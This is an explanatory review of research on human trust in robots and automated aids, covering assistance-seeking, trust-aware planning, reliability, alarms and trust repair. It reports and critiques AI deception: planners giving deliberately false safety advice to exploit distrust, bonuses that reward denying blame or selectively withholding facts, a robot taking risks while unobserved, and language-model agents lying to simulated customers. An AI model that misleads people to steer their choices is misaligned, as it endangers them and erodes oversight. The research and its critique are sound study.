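Asking for help is an honest option that the table-clearing robot lacked. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested this in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* with a simulated robot that collects items from grocery shelves. A person watches through its cameras and can take over with a joystick. Alone, the robot succeeds in 97% of easy trials and 75% of hard ones, in which an obstacle blocks the direct path to the item.

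The team earns 3 points when the robot succeeds and loses 4 when it fails. It earns 1 point if the robot asks for help and nothing if the person interrupts. The person does the same work with the joystick in the last two cases, so the scoring favors a robot that asks.

In a model fitted to data from 33 people, trust is a hidden state that is either high or low. In hard trials, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. They almost always let it continue in easy trials. Success in a hard trial restored low trust 64% of the time, while success in an easy trial did not restore it at all. This suggests that starting with easy jobs, as the table-clearing robot did, may not always work. People learn little about how a robot handles obstacles by watching it pick an item from a clear shelf.

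Asking for help in a hard trial restored low trust 13% of the time, perhaps because it made the robot seem careful. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could be zero. The model was based on less data about people with low trust, because most participants trusted the robot from the start.

The best policy was never to ask in easy trials, and to ask in hard ones unless the chance that trust was high exceeded about 73%. If nobody interrupts, attempting a hard item is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. With interruptions included, it is worth about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when trust is low. Asking is always worth 1 point, so the two options are equally good when the chance of high trust is about 73%.

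A robot that considered only the current trial would therefore behave in the same way. In this task, estimating when an interruption was likely improved the planner's performance, while building trust for later trials made almost no difference. This helps designers, because a robot that only has to recognise low trust needs a much simpler model than one that has to manipulate trust.

The policy depends on the robot having an accurate estimate of its own chance of success. An uninterrupted attempt is better than a request for help only if that chance is above 5/7, or about 71%. The robot's actual chance was 75%. If it had been 70%, the robot should have asked for help in every hard trial, however much the person trusted it.

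In a second experiment, with usable data from 18 people, each person worked with both the trust-aware robot and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 points with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. Trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 50.7 for the trust-aware robot and 44.9 for the other, so asking for help improved the score without reducing people's trust in the robot.

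The size of the improvement may be partly luck. A robot that never asked and was never interrupted would average about 81 points over the 40 trials, so a median of 84 is higher than the model predicts even for ideal teamwork. The comparison robot was also weak. According to the first experiment, attempting every hard item would earn 1.02 points per hard trial, almost the same as the 1 point for always asking. A robot that asked for help in every hard trial would have been a useful third option, because it needs no model of trust and an operator could predict exactly when it would ask.

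### When the operator has other work

Military operators usually have more to do than watch one robot. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had people keep a cursor on a moving ball while supervising the shelf robot. The planner estimated their trust and their engagement in the ball task. People interrupted the robot in about 10% of cases, compared with 17% in an earlier experiment without the ball.

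The resulting robot asked for help with hard items when the person was doing badly at the ball task, since that suggested they were already watching the robot closely. When the person was absorbed in the ball task, it asked only if trust was low. In a test with five people, the median score was 65.75 points, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and total interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The researchers fitted the model to only 11 people, so both results are preliminary.

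Under this policy, the robot is most willing to attempt a hard job alone when the person is least likely to stop it. That makes sense if interruptions are usually mistakes, as they were in this task, where an attempt was worth slightly more than a request for help. But if the robot overestimates its own ability, the policy is unsafe, because the robot takes its worst risks while nobody is watching. A scout should therefore have a fixed list of decisions, such as entering water or leaving an agreed route, that it must refer to its operator however busy the operator seems.

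### A later test with drivers

In the newest test, people drove another car instead of being in charge of the robot. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane. Each person faced 20 merges with each of three versions of the car. The first version behaved predictably and signaled that it would give way. The second stayed unpredictable so that drivers would be cautious and let it in. The third switched between the two, becoming less predictable when too many of its recent merges had failed or when the driver seemed to expect it to give way.

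On a seven-point scale, drivers gave the predictable car a median trust rating of 5, the switching car a 3, and the unpredictable car a 2. But they learned to take advantage of the predictable car and blocked it more over time, while the switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one. The switching car's planner, unlike the others in this section, counts trust directly in its score. Even so, as in the wine glass simulation, the behavior that earned the most trust did not do the job best.

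The method would suit the scout badly because an operator who can't predict the scout can use a stop control, whereas a driver competing for space in a lane may give way to a car they can't predict. People also found the switching car less comfortable and harder to anticipate than the predictable one. A teammate that shares its operator's goal can usually get the same cooperation by asking.

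## Can a robot be rewarded for gaining trust without misleading people?

A designer can also give the robot's planner a bonus for gaining trust, on top of its reward for the mission. In simulations, such a bonus has made a robot's advice more honest. But it rewards whatever raises the designer's measure of trust, which can include bad advice or a convenient excuse after a failure. Alternatively, the robot can learn what its teammate cares about. In experiments with people, this has sometimes raised trust but has not clearly improved the team's results.

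### Advice on protective gear

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that advises a soldier during reconnaissance. The pair search 15 sites in a town. At each site, the robot goes in first, scans for threats and recommends whether the soldier should put on heavy protective gear. The gear prevents injury but takes time to put on. The soldier also has a pre-mission estimate of the danger, which is usually less accurate than the robot's scan.

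The model calculates trust from two running totals, one for good experience with the robot and one for bad:

trust = good experience ÷ (good experience + bad experience)

With 100 units of good experience and 50 of bad, trust is 0.67. A success adds 10 good units and raises trust to 110 ÷ 160, or 0.69. A failure adds 20 bad units and lowers it to 100 ÷ 170, or 0.59. One failure lowers trust nearly four times as much as one success raises it. The robot's advice counts as a success if it recommends gear when the soldier finds a threat, or no gear when the soldier finds none.

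The rule comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), where it predicted most participants' trust well but fitted others badly. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues also found that people's trust changes in different ways in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022).

The mission loses one point for each unit of health and 0.2 points for each unit of time, which gives these costs for each site:

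| What is at the site | Soldier wears the gear | Soldier goes without |
|---|---|---|
| A threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

### Why a mission-only reward can produce false advice

The robot's best advice depends on how its planner models a soldier who doesn't follow that advice. Guo and his co-authors compared a "disuse" model, in which such a soldier relies on the earlier estimate, with a "reverse psychology" model, in which the soldier does the opposite of the advice. In both models, the probability that the soldier follows the advice equals the soldier's trust.

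Suppose trust is one third and the chance of a threat is 90%. The average penalty is about 60 points for wearing the gear and about 100 for going without. If the robot recommends the gear, a soldier who fits the reverse psychology model wears it only a third of the time, and the average penalty is 86 points. If the robot recommends going without, the soldier wears the gear two thirds of the time, and the average penalty falls to 73. A planner that counts only the mission therefore falsely advises the soldier to go without the gear.

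The false advice will probably prove wrong, which lowers trust to 0.29 and makes false advice more effective at the next site. This gives the planner an incentive to lower trust that is already low. It does so even when trust is slightly above one half, because failures change trust faster than successes do, so the robot can reach a useful level of distrust sooner than a useful level of trust.

Under the disuse model, false advice has no such benefit, and the simulated robot never gave any. A soldier who ignores the robot makes the same choice whatever it recommends, and one who follows it does better with good advice.

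### What a bonus for trust changes

To correct the false advice, the researchers added a bonus whenever the robot's advice matched what the soldier found. The bonus shrinks as the mission goes on, so that the robot builds trust early and concentrates on the mission later. At site *k*, the bonus is 80 ÷ (1 + e^(0.5*k*)), or about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 1 from the ninth onward.

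In the example above, honest advice matches the outcome 90% of the time and false advice 10% of the time. At the first site, honest advice earns 0.8 × 30 = 24 points more in bonus, which outweighs the 13 points that false advice saves. By the third site, it earns only about 12 points more. A planner that considered one site at a time would return to false advice there unless trust had risen enough. A soldier whose trust starts at 0.33 needs five successes in a row before it reaches one half.

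The researchers ran each combination of settings 10,000 times, without human participants. The table shows average mission scores for a robot with accurate sensors whose planner assumed reverse psychology. Scores closer to zero are better, and the figures in brackets are average trust at the end.

| Starting trust | What the soldier does when not following advice | Mission-only reward | With the trust bonus |
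|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 (0.60) | −801 (0.63) |
| 0.67 | Uses their own estimate | −716 (0.60) | −698 (0.63) |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| 0.33 | Uses their own estimate | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |

When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely worsened the mission score. When trust started at 0.33 and the soldier actually did the opposite of what the robot advised, the bonus worsened the score by 65 points, or about 8%. The bonus improved the score when the soldier ignored the robot instead, because false advice had been doing harm without steering the soldier towards the right choice.

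The bonus also seems to have removed only part of the false advice when trust started low. A robot whose planner assumed disuse, and so always advised honestly, ended these missions with average trust of 0.48, compared with 0.35 for the robot with the bonus. At the last site, the planner with the bonus still chose false advice when trust was low, because the bonus was almost zero and no later sites remained where added trust could help.

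### Do distrustful people do the opposite?

The assumption about how a distrustful soldier responds to advice matters more than the bonus for gaining trust. With trust starting at 0.33 and a mission-only reward, the honest robot scored −711 when the soldier relied on their own estimate, 98 points better than the robot that expected the soldier to do the opposite of its advice. When the soldier did the opposite, the honest robot scored −878, 110 points worse than the other robot. False advice therefore scores better on average only if nearly half or more of distrustful soldiers do the opposite of what they are told.

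Guo and his co-authors based the reverse psychology model on research into how people influence each other, not on experiments with robots. A later experiment gives some evidence against the model. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave students a similar search task with 40 sites. In one condition, participants rated their trust at 0.42 on average but accepted about 28 of the 40 recommendations. If people followed advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise did the opposite, they would have accepted about 17.

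This comparison is rough because a trust rating doesn't directly measure how likely someone is to follow advice. But it fits people who often ignored the robot and sometimes reached the same decision themselves. A designer who can make a robot honest by correcting its model of people should do that before adding a bonus.

### When good advice looks bad

A bonus for matching the outcome also conflicts with the mission, because good advice can turn out to have been unnecessary. Using the figures in the table, the average loss is 50 + 11*d* points with the gear and 6 + 104*d* without it, where *d* is the chance of a threat. Gear is the better choice once *d* passes 44 ÷ 93, or about 47%, but the bonus favours recommending it only above 50%.

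With these penalties, the mission and the bonus call for different advice only in a narrow range of threat probabilities. But suppose a commander weights the soldier's health five times as heavily. Advising gear is then better for the mission once the chance of a threat passes about 9%, but it is still better for earning the bonus only above 50%. At a 40% chance, wearing the gear loses 56 points on average and going without loses 208. The bonus still gives the robot a reason to advise against gear, because that advice will match the outcome six times in ten.

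The bonus in the paper would usually be too small to change the advice. At the first site, it favours "no gear" by about 6 points, while the mission favours "gear" by about 50 if trust is 0.67 and the soldier fits the reverse psychology model. If a designer made the bonus nine times larger to build trust faster, the robot would recommend "no gear" instead and put the soldier in danger.

Giving the bonus for the recommendation with the lower expected cost would remove this conflict from the reward, but a soldier who judges advice by what happens next would still do so. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found this problem when they simulated an extremely cautious person working with an equally cautious robot. Trust was generally very low, even though the two agreed on what mattered. The robot recommended protection because it was the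 safer choice on average, and the simulated person counted this as bad advice whenever no threat appeared.

To gain trust without misleading people, a robot needs a way to show that its advice was reasonable. It could give the chance of a threat with each recommendation, and the soldier could later check whether threats appeared at about four in ten of the sites it rated at 40%.

### A limit on what trust may cost

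In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) designed a bonus that, unlike the 2021 one, limits how much mission performance the robot may give up. They give each state of trust a score and reward the robot for the change in that score from one site to the next. Over a whole mission, the intermediate scores cancel out, so the total bonus depends only on where trust starts and ends, and the robot can't increase it by losing trust and winning it back.

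Their formula for the bonus at each site is

bonus = ε ÷ (γ^*N* × *N* × *w*) × (γ × *new* − *old*)

Here ε is the largest mission loss the designer will accept, *N* is the number of sites, and *w* is the good experience that one success adds. *Old* and *new* are the soldier's total good experience before and after the site. The planner multiplies points by γ for each site it looks ahead, so later points count for less. The researchers set γ at 0.9.

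The division makes each success worth ε ÷ *N*, wherever in the mission it comes, so the total bonus for a perfect record is exactly ε points higher than for a record with no successes. A planner therefore has no reason to give up more than ε points of mission performance for a larger bonus, and the expected mission loss can't exceed the cap.

A small cap on the bonus protects the mission, but the robot may still give false advice. With 15 sites and a cap of 30 points, each success is worth 2 points. In the earlier example, honest advice would earn about 1.6 points more in bonus, much less than the 13 points that false advice saves at the first site. With a cap of 300 points, honest advice would earn 16 points more, enough to change the decision if the planner considered only that site. But losses over a whole mission in the 2021 simulations totaled about 800 points, before discounting later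 sites, so a cap of 300 allows a large loss to the mission.

The researchers' simulation shows the same pattern. In the case they examined, the robot estimated a 6% chance of a threat at the first site, so the honest advice was to go without gear. With a cap of zero, the robot reversed its advice once trust fell below about one half. With a cap of 30, it advised honestly at some lower levels of trust, and with a cap of 300, it did so in most cases. The mission loss stayed within the cap each time.

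Oddly, with a cap of 300, missions that started with low trust had the highest combined score for mission and bonus. The researchers suggest that low trust offers more opportunity to earn the bonus. A simpler explanation is that the formula subtracts an amount for the good experience the soldier already has at the start. The robot can't change that amount, so the subtraction doesn't affect its advice or give it a reason to lower trust.

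The cap applies to the model's predicted average loss. The loss from an unprotected encounter with a threat is 49 points greater than from a protected one, so a cap of 30 would permit an extra unprotected encounter in about six missions out of ten if the whole loss fell at the first site. The guarantee also fails if the planner is wrong about how the soldier reacts, and these simulations all assumed reverse psychology.

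The researchers also describe a bonus for moving trust towards a target instead of always raising it. This is closer to calibration, but in their model trust changes only through successes and failures. If trust is above the target, the robot can lower it only by giving advice that turns out to be wrong, so the bonus can again reward deliberate failure.

### Other ways to earn the bonus

A robot that can talk can gain trust in ways other than giving good advice. In the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, data from 16 people suggested that high trust stayed high after a failure 88% of the time if the robot denied responsibility. It stayed high 83% of the time after a short explanation, 74% after a long one, and 67% after an apology with a promise to do better. If trust was already low, denial never restored it, while a long explanation restored it 10% of the time.

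A trust bonus could therefore reward a robot for denying blame, which the researchers accept only when the robot is not at fault. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an earlier navigation experiment with a similar result, in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and attributing the failure to a lack of integrity repaired it least.

Preventing the robot from making false statements helps, but *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even if every statement is true. The reconnaissance robot could report that it had found no threat without mentioning that dust had hidden half the building. A designer therefore has to specify what the robot must disclose, such as how much of the site it scanned, as well as what it must not say.

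Trust also makes deception more effective. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested language-model agents on simulated customers. Among the 11 models that lied most readily without being told to, the rate of lying stayed near 38% however much the customer trusted them at the start. But lies succeeded about 18% of the time when trust was low and 58% when it was high, and customers who started with more trust lost more of it. The customers were also AI agents, so these figures do not measure how people react.

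The plate-carrying example from Losey and Sadigh suggests that people can protect themselves from being misled by knowing both the robot's abilities and its incentives. In one version, the person is fairly sure from the start that carrying plates is easy for the robot. If they also know that the robot might act to influence them, the robot gains nothing by bringing only one plate, so it carries all four. If they assume that the robot never acts to influence them, it can still mislead them by bringing only one, and they conclude that carrying is about twice as hard for the robot as it really is.

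But that protection failed when the person knew little about the robot's abilities, because even someone who expected strategic behavior could not tell a weak robot from one that was not trying. Training soldiers to be suspicious therefore cannot replace showing them what the robot can do.

Misleading actions can sometimes benefit the person. In another simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person to do more of the work, and the final result was better for both. As with the protective gear, though, the benefit depended on predicting the person's reaction correctly. If the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions as the planner expected, the strategy could do worse than simply pushing towards the goal.

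People may also dislike being misled even when it is fun. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people found a robot more enjoyable and slightly more competent when it playfully pretended to hand something over than when it handed the item over directly, but they also rated it as less reliable, ethical and transparent. A designer who used enjoyment or competence ratings to measure trust would have rewarded the robot for deceiving people.

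The automated car built by Mun and colleagues shows a way to keep the trust term from affecting safety. Its planner minimises

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

where β sets the balance between making other drivers give way and keeping their trust. The trust cost is low when the driver can predict the car and expects it to yield, so it measures predictability and not trust itself. The planner also adds a penalty of a billion points to any manoeuvre with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. No gain in influence or trust can make up for that. An advice robot could apply the same kind of penalty to recommendations that its own scan contradicts, so that no bonus or mission saving would justify them.

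### Learning what the teammate cares about

Sometimes a soldier distrusts good advice because it serves someone else's priorities. A robot that prioritizes speed will recommend going without protection at sites where a cautious soldier would want it. A bonus for gaining trust might lead the robot to match the soldier's preference some of the time, but the robot's goal would still differ from the soldier's.

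In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) instead had the robot learn how its teammate weighs health against time. Their planner assumes that people who don't follow advice use their own judgement and usually pick the option they value more. The researchers argue that such a robot needs no trust bonus as long as it shares the person's priorities. It has nothing to gain from false advice, because good advice serves both of them. If their priorities differ, the robot could still gain by giving welcome advice now and using the resulting trust to promote its own priorities later.

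The robot learns from the advice people accept and refuse. In an invented example, the robot starts by treating a soldier as equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about speed. At a fairly risky site, a safety-minded soldier would choose protection 90% of the time and a speed-minded one 20% of the time. The robot recommends going without protection. Trust is 0.5, so the soldier follows the advice automatically half the time and uses their own judgement the other half. A safety-minded soldier therefore refuses 45% of the time and a speed-minded one 10% of the time. After a refusal, the robot's estimate of the chance that the soldier is safety-minded rises from 50% to 82%.

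The robot learns less from an acceptance, because a trusting soldier might accept either way. In this example, an acceptance lowers the chance from 50% to 38%. If trust were 0.9, the chance would fall only to 48%. Since the robot learns less from agreement as trust rises, it should ask a trusting teammate about their priorities instead of inferring them.

Bhat, Shi and colleagues tested this approach with 54 students, who searched a simulated town on a computer. At each site, they could go straight in or spend about 15 seconds bringing up an armored robot for protection. Every participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the adviser. One used its own priorities and assumed the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's priorities to predict their reactions, but still based its advice on its own. The third learned the participant's priorities and based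 its advice on those.

For 30 of the students, the adviser started with a good estimate of typical priorities, based on earlier participants from the same university. For the other 24, it started with no such information. The performance score combined the health and time left at the end, weighted by each participant's stated priorities.

| Starting information | Version of the adviser | Average trust (0 to 1) | Advice accepted, out of 40 | Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | Team performance |
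|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate | Kept its own priorities | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.3 | 61 |
| Good estimate | Learned but kept its own | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.1 | 60 |
| Good estimate | Adopted the participant's | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.7 | 56 |
| None | Kept its own priorities | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.2 | 46 |
| None | Learned but kept its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.4 | 49 |
| None | Adopted the participant's | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.6 | 52 |

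Without a good estimate, adopting the participant's priorities substantially raised trust and acceptance. Participants also felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better, but no performance difference within either group was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that people trusted advice more when it matched their priorities, but not that following it helped them reach their own goals more often.

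When the adviser started with a good estimate of participants' priorities, learning brought no measurable benefit, and participants intended to rely less on the adviser that adapted than on the one that assumed they shared its priorities. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made it less predictable. Without learning, the adviser with a good estimate earned at least as much trust as the one that had to learn from nothing. That comparison is between different groups of students, but it suggests that asking a unit about its priorities before a mission could provide much of the benefit of learning them during it.

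In 2023, Bhat and colleagues reported similar gains in trust among 12 engineering students. They were still collecting data, so those students may be among the 24 and may not add independent evidence.

Learning a teammate's priorities matters most when the danger is high. In the 2024 simulation by Bhat and colleagues, mismatched priorities did little harm to trust when threats were rare, because risky and cautious advice both tended to end without injury. When 70% of sites held a threat, a cautious person paired with a risk-taking robot could end the mission with very little trust in the robot. A robot might therefore seem well matched to its unit in quiet training but lose the unit's trust in combat.

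In experiments described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), people rated robots as less trustworthy when the robots had the wrong model of their attitude to risk, and their trust in these robots declined over time. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, studied priorities that change during a mission, such as those of a soldier who becomes more cautious after an injury. They learned such priorities from an online study. In tests conducted only in simulation, a robot that used these priorities gained more trust and performed better than one with fixed priorities.

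A robot that adopts a soldier's priorities can still fail the team mission. A soldier who insists on protection at every site may be safe and satisfied while the patrol that depends on the search arrives too late. The experiments avoided this conflict because they let participants decide what counted as success. In a real unit, a commander could set limits, such as always using protection when the chance of a threat is above 50% and never when it is below 5%, and let the robot follow the soldier's preferences between those limits.

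## How does reliability shape reliance?

A robot that shares its teammate's priorities can still be wrong about the riverbed. How often it is wrong, and in what way, affects whether people rely on it and whether they should. Reliability is how often a machine performs its function correctly under stated conditions, so a single figure is misleading if those conditions change. Suppose the scout judges the ground correctly 98% of the time on gravel and 70% of the time on mud. It will be right about 95% of the time on a route that is nine-tenths gravel and one-tenth mud, but only 84% of the time on a route that is half of each. An operator who has heard only the 95% figure will rely on it too much on the muddier route.

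The machine's instructions can also change its reliability. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI models that, when given a narrow task, leave out hazards they would otherwise report. A drone ordered to count vehicles might therefore omit a person it would have reported if asked to describe the whole scene. Testers should give a machine the same instructions its operators will.

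### False alarms and misses

Two equally reliable machines can also make different kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to warn about a real problem. Designers trade one against the other when they decide how much evidence should trigger a warning.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots flew to targets, searched the ground for others and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for these failures, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these alarms missed one of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, while the other missed three and gave one false alarm.

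| Alarm | Share of gaze on the gauges | Time before first look at the gauges | Failures noticed while busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 seconds | 92% |
| Always right | 5.7% | 4.5 seconds | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 seconds | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4 seconds | 58% |

Pilots whose alarm missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alarm, which took their eyes off the ground they were meant to search. But when the alarm sounded, they looked at once. Pilots who had heard false alarms took four times as long to look, and then spent about seven more seconds checking the gauges before they responded. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small and the alarms made only a few errors each.

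Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, exposed people to many more errors. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also for 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another sounded for only eight of the failures and never gave a false alarm. Each alarm was right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%.

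Only 56% of the first system's alarms were real, but its silence always meant that nothing was wrong, so an ideal operator would ignore the gauge while that system was silent. The second system's silence was right only 56% of the time, but all its alarms were real, so an ideal operator would respond to them without checking.

Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it in 0.37 seconds, as fast as people with a perfect alarm, while those with the false-alarm-prone one took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure. The second group also tracked worse while their alarm was silent, with an average error of 243 on the experiment's scale, compared with no more than 131 for people with a perfect alarm or none. They seem to have kept checking the gauge when they had no need to. False alarms therefore weakened people's reliance on both the alarm and its silence, while misses weakened only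 their reliance on silence. The researchers suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is faulty. The frequent sounds may also have distracted them.

This doesn't mean that designers should always prefer misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that a train that misses a person on the track may kill them, while a false alarm may only cause a delay. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the train should brake whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about 0.1%, and many of those stops will be unnecessary. A computer can keep braking that often, but a person who had to confirm every alarm would probably start to ignore them, and the protection would be lost.

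### Is an unreliable aid worse than none?

In both experiments, people with a 60% reliable alarm did worse on some measures than people with no alarm. An often-cited estimate by Wickens and Dixon (2007) is that an aid starts to help at about 70% reliability. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to help at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

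Rein and his co-authors repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was deciding how to display predicted aircraft conflicts to controllers. They used effect sizes instead of significance scores and dropped studies without a proper comparison. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed at 65%, but the interval now ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation in the results.

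The crossing point also depends heavily on two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid did any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks, and one was the published version of the experiment with 32 students. Rein and colleagues note that the other ten studies alone would give no crossing point.

A fixed threshold is unlikely, because an aid's benefit depends on how well people do without it. If operators accept advice whether or not it is right, an aid that is right 65% of the time helps someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, but an aid that is right 85% of the time harms someone who would be right 90% of the time alone. Checking advice also takes time from other work, which may explain why unreliable aids were harmful in the flying tasks. In one visual-search study that Rein and colleagues included, an aid that was 67% reliable helped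 a great deal.

People can also benefit from poor advice if they learn how far to trust it. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with simulated agents, not people. In a chase game where scores closer to zero were better, agents averaged −10.7 without advice, −13.7 when they always followed a poor adviser, and −8.0 when they learned how reliable the adviser was. The agents had no second task to neglect, so people might benefit less. But the result suggests that low reliability alone is not a reason to discard an aid. Designers should compare how the same operators perform with and without it.

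### Coping when the machine fails

More capable automation can leave operators with so little to do that they may struggle to take over when it fails. The main evidence is an analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took on later stages of a job, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or if it gave people less control at any stage. They then calculated how closely the ranking of systems by degree of automation matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

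| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| People's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some role in choosing actions. But the published results imply that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlations also show only the direction of the effect,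 not how much worse people performed.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The trade-off may still occur in real work, but their objection means that a squadron should test for it with its own crews and equipment.

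A weapons simulation gives some support for keeping people involved. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves after the computer found and identified the target than when the computer did everything. This arrangement works only when a person has time to act.

Higher reliability can cause a similar problem even if the machine's role stays the same. In the earlier example, a watchful operator catches four out of five of the scout's failures, and the team loses 1% of outings. Engineers then cut the scout's failure rate from 5% to 2%. The scout now fails once in 50 outings instead of once in 20, so the operator pays less attention and catches only three in ten failures. The team loses 0.7 × 2% = 1.4% of outings, more than before. The upgrade helps only if the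 operator still catches more than half of the failures.

### What a failure does to trust

Failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a ratio of about 1.5 from a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. If every failure lowered trust by 1.5 points and every success raised it by one, a robot would have to succeed more than 60% of the time to gain trust on average.

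But not everyone reacts this way. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported when their trust rose or fell. The researchers fitted a model to each person's reports and sorted the models into groups. About 33% of people lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, while 59% gained and lost trust at similar speeds. The remaining 8%, probably four people, gained trust quickly and lost it slowly. Predicting everyone's trust from one average rule will therefore give wrong estimates for many operators.

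The timing of a failure matters too. The rule from the protective-gear simulation keeps running totals of good and bad experience. Suppose trust starts at 0.67, as in the earlier example, and the robot fails once in ten outings. If it fails on the first outing, trust drops to 0.59 and then recovers to 0.73. If it fails on the last, trust first climbs to 0.79 and then falls to 0.73. Trust averages 0.67 over the ten outings if the failure comes first and 0.74 if it comes last, so an early failure gives the operator more reason to press stop in the meantime. A questionnaire at the end would miss this difference, because the rule adds up experience and reaches the same total either way.

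That rule probably understates the effect of late failures. Williams and colleagues calculated performance by comparing recent results with the longer-term average, so a decline after a period of good results lowered the robots' measured performance even if they were still finding survivors. A late failure can also do more damage to the mission, because an operator who has seen many successes may no longer be watching.

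### What apologies and explanations restore

A machine that has failed can apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better or deny fault. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox and colleagues, 2021), participants carried out a simulated mission with an artificial teammate that failed to warn them of an approaching enemy. Trust recovered significantly only when the teammate expressed regret, and recovered more when it also gave an explanation.

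Attempts to repair trust seem to have a limit. Kalluri reports that Esterwood and Robert found in 2023 that after three failures, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness. In a second paper that year, they found that apologies worked better when people thought the robot could have emotions, and explanations worked better when people thought it acted intentionally. An apology from a plain tracked vehicle may therefore do little to restore trust.

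Newer work also suggests that words have a limited ability to restore trust. In the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, even a long explanation rarely restored low trust. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, the kind of failure affected ratings. Repeating one failure may have done less harm there because a consistent fault is easier to understand and work around. An explanation can even do harm if the failure was a deliberate choice to put speed above a teammate's safety.

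Restoring trust is useful only if the machine deserves it. If the scout apologises for getting stuck but still can't recognise wet mud, an operator who forgives it will let it get stuck again. It would be better for the scout to explain that its judgement is poor on wet ground, so that the operator trusts it less there and as much as before elsewhere. If engineers have fixed the fault, the scout should be able to show that it now handles mud correctly.

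### Reliability against transparency in a simulation

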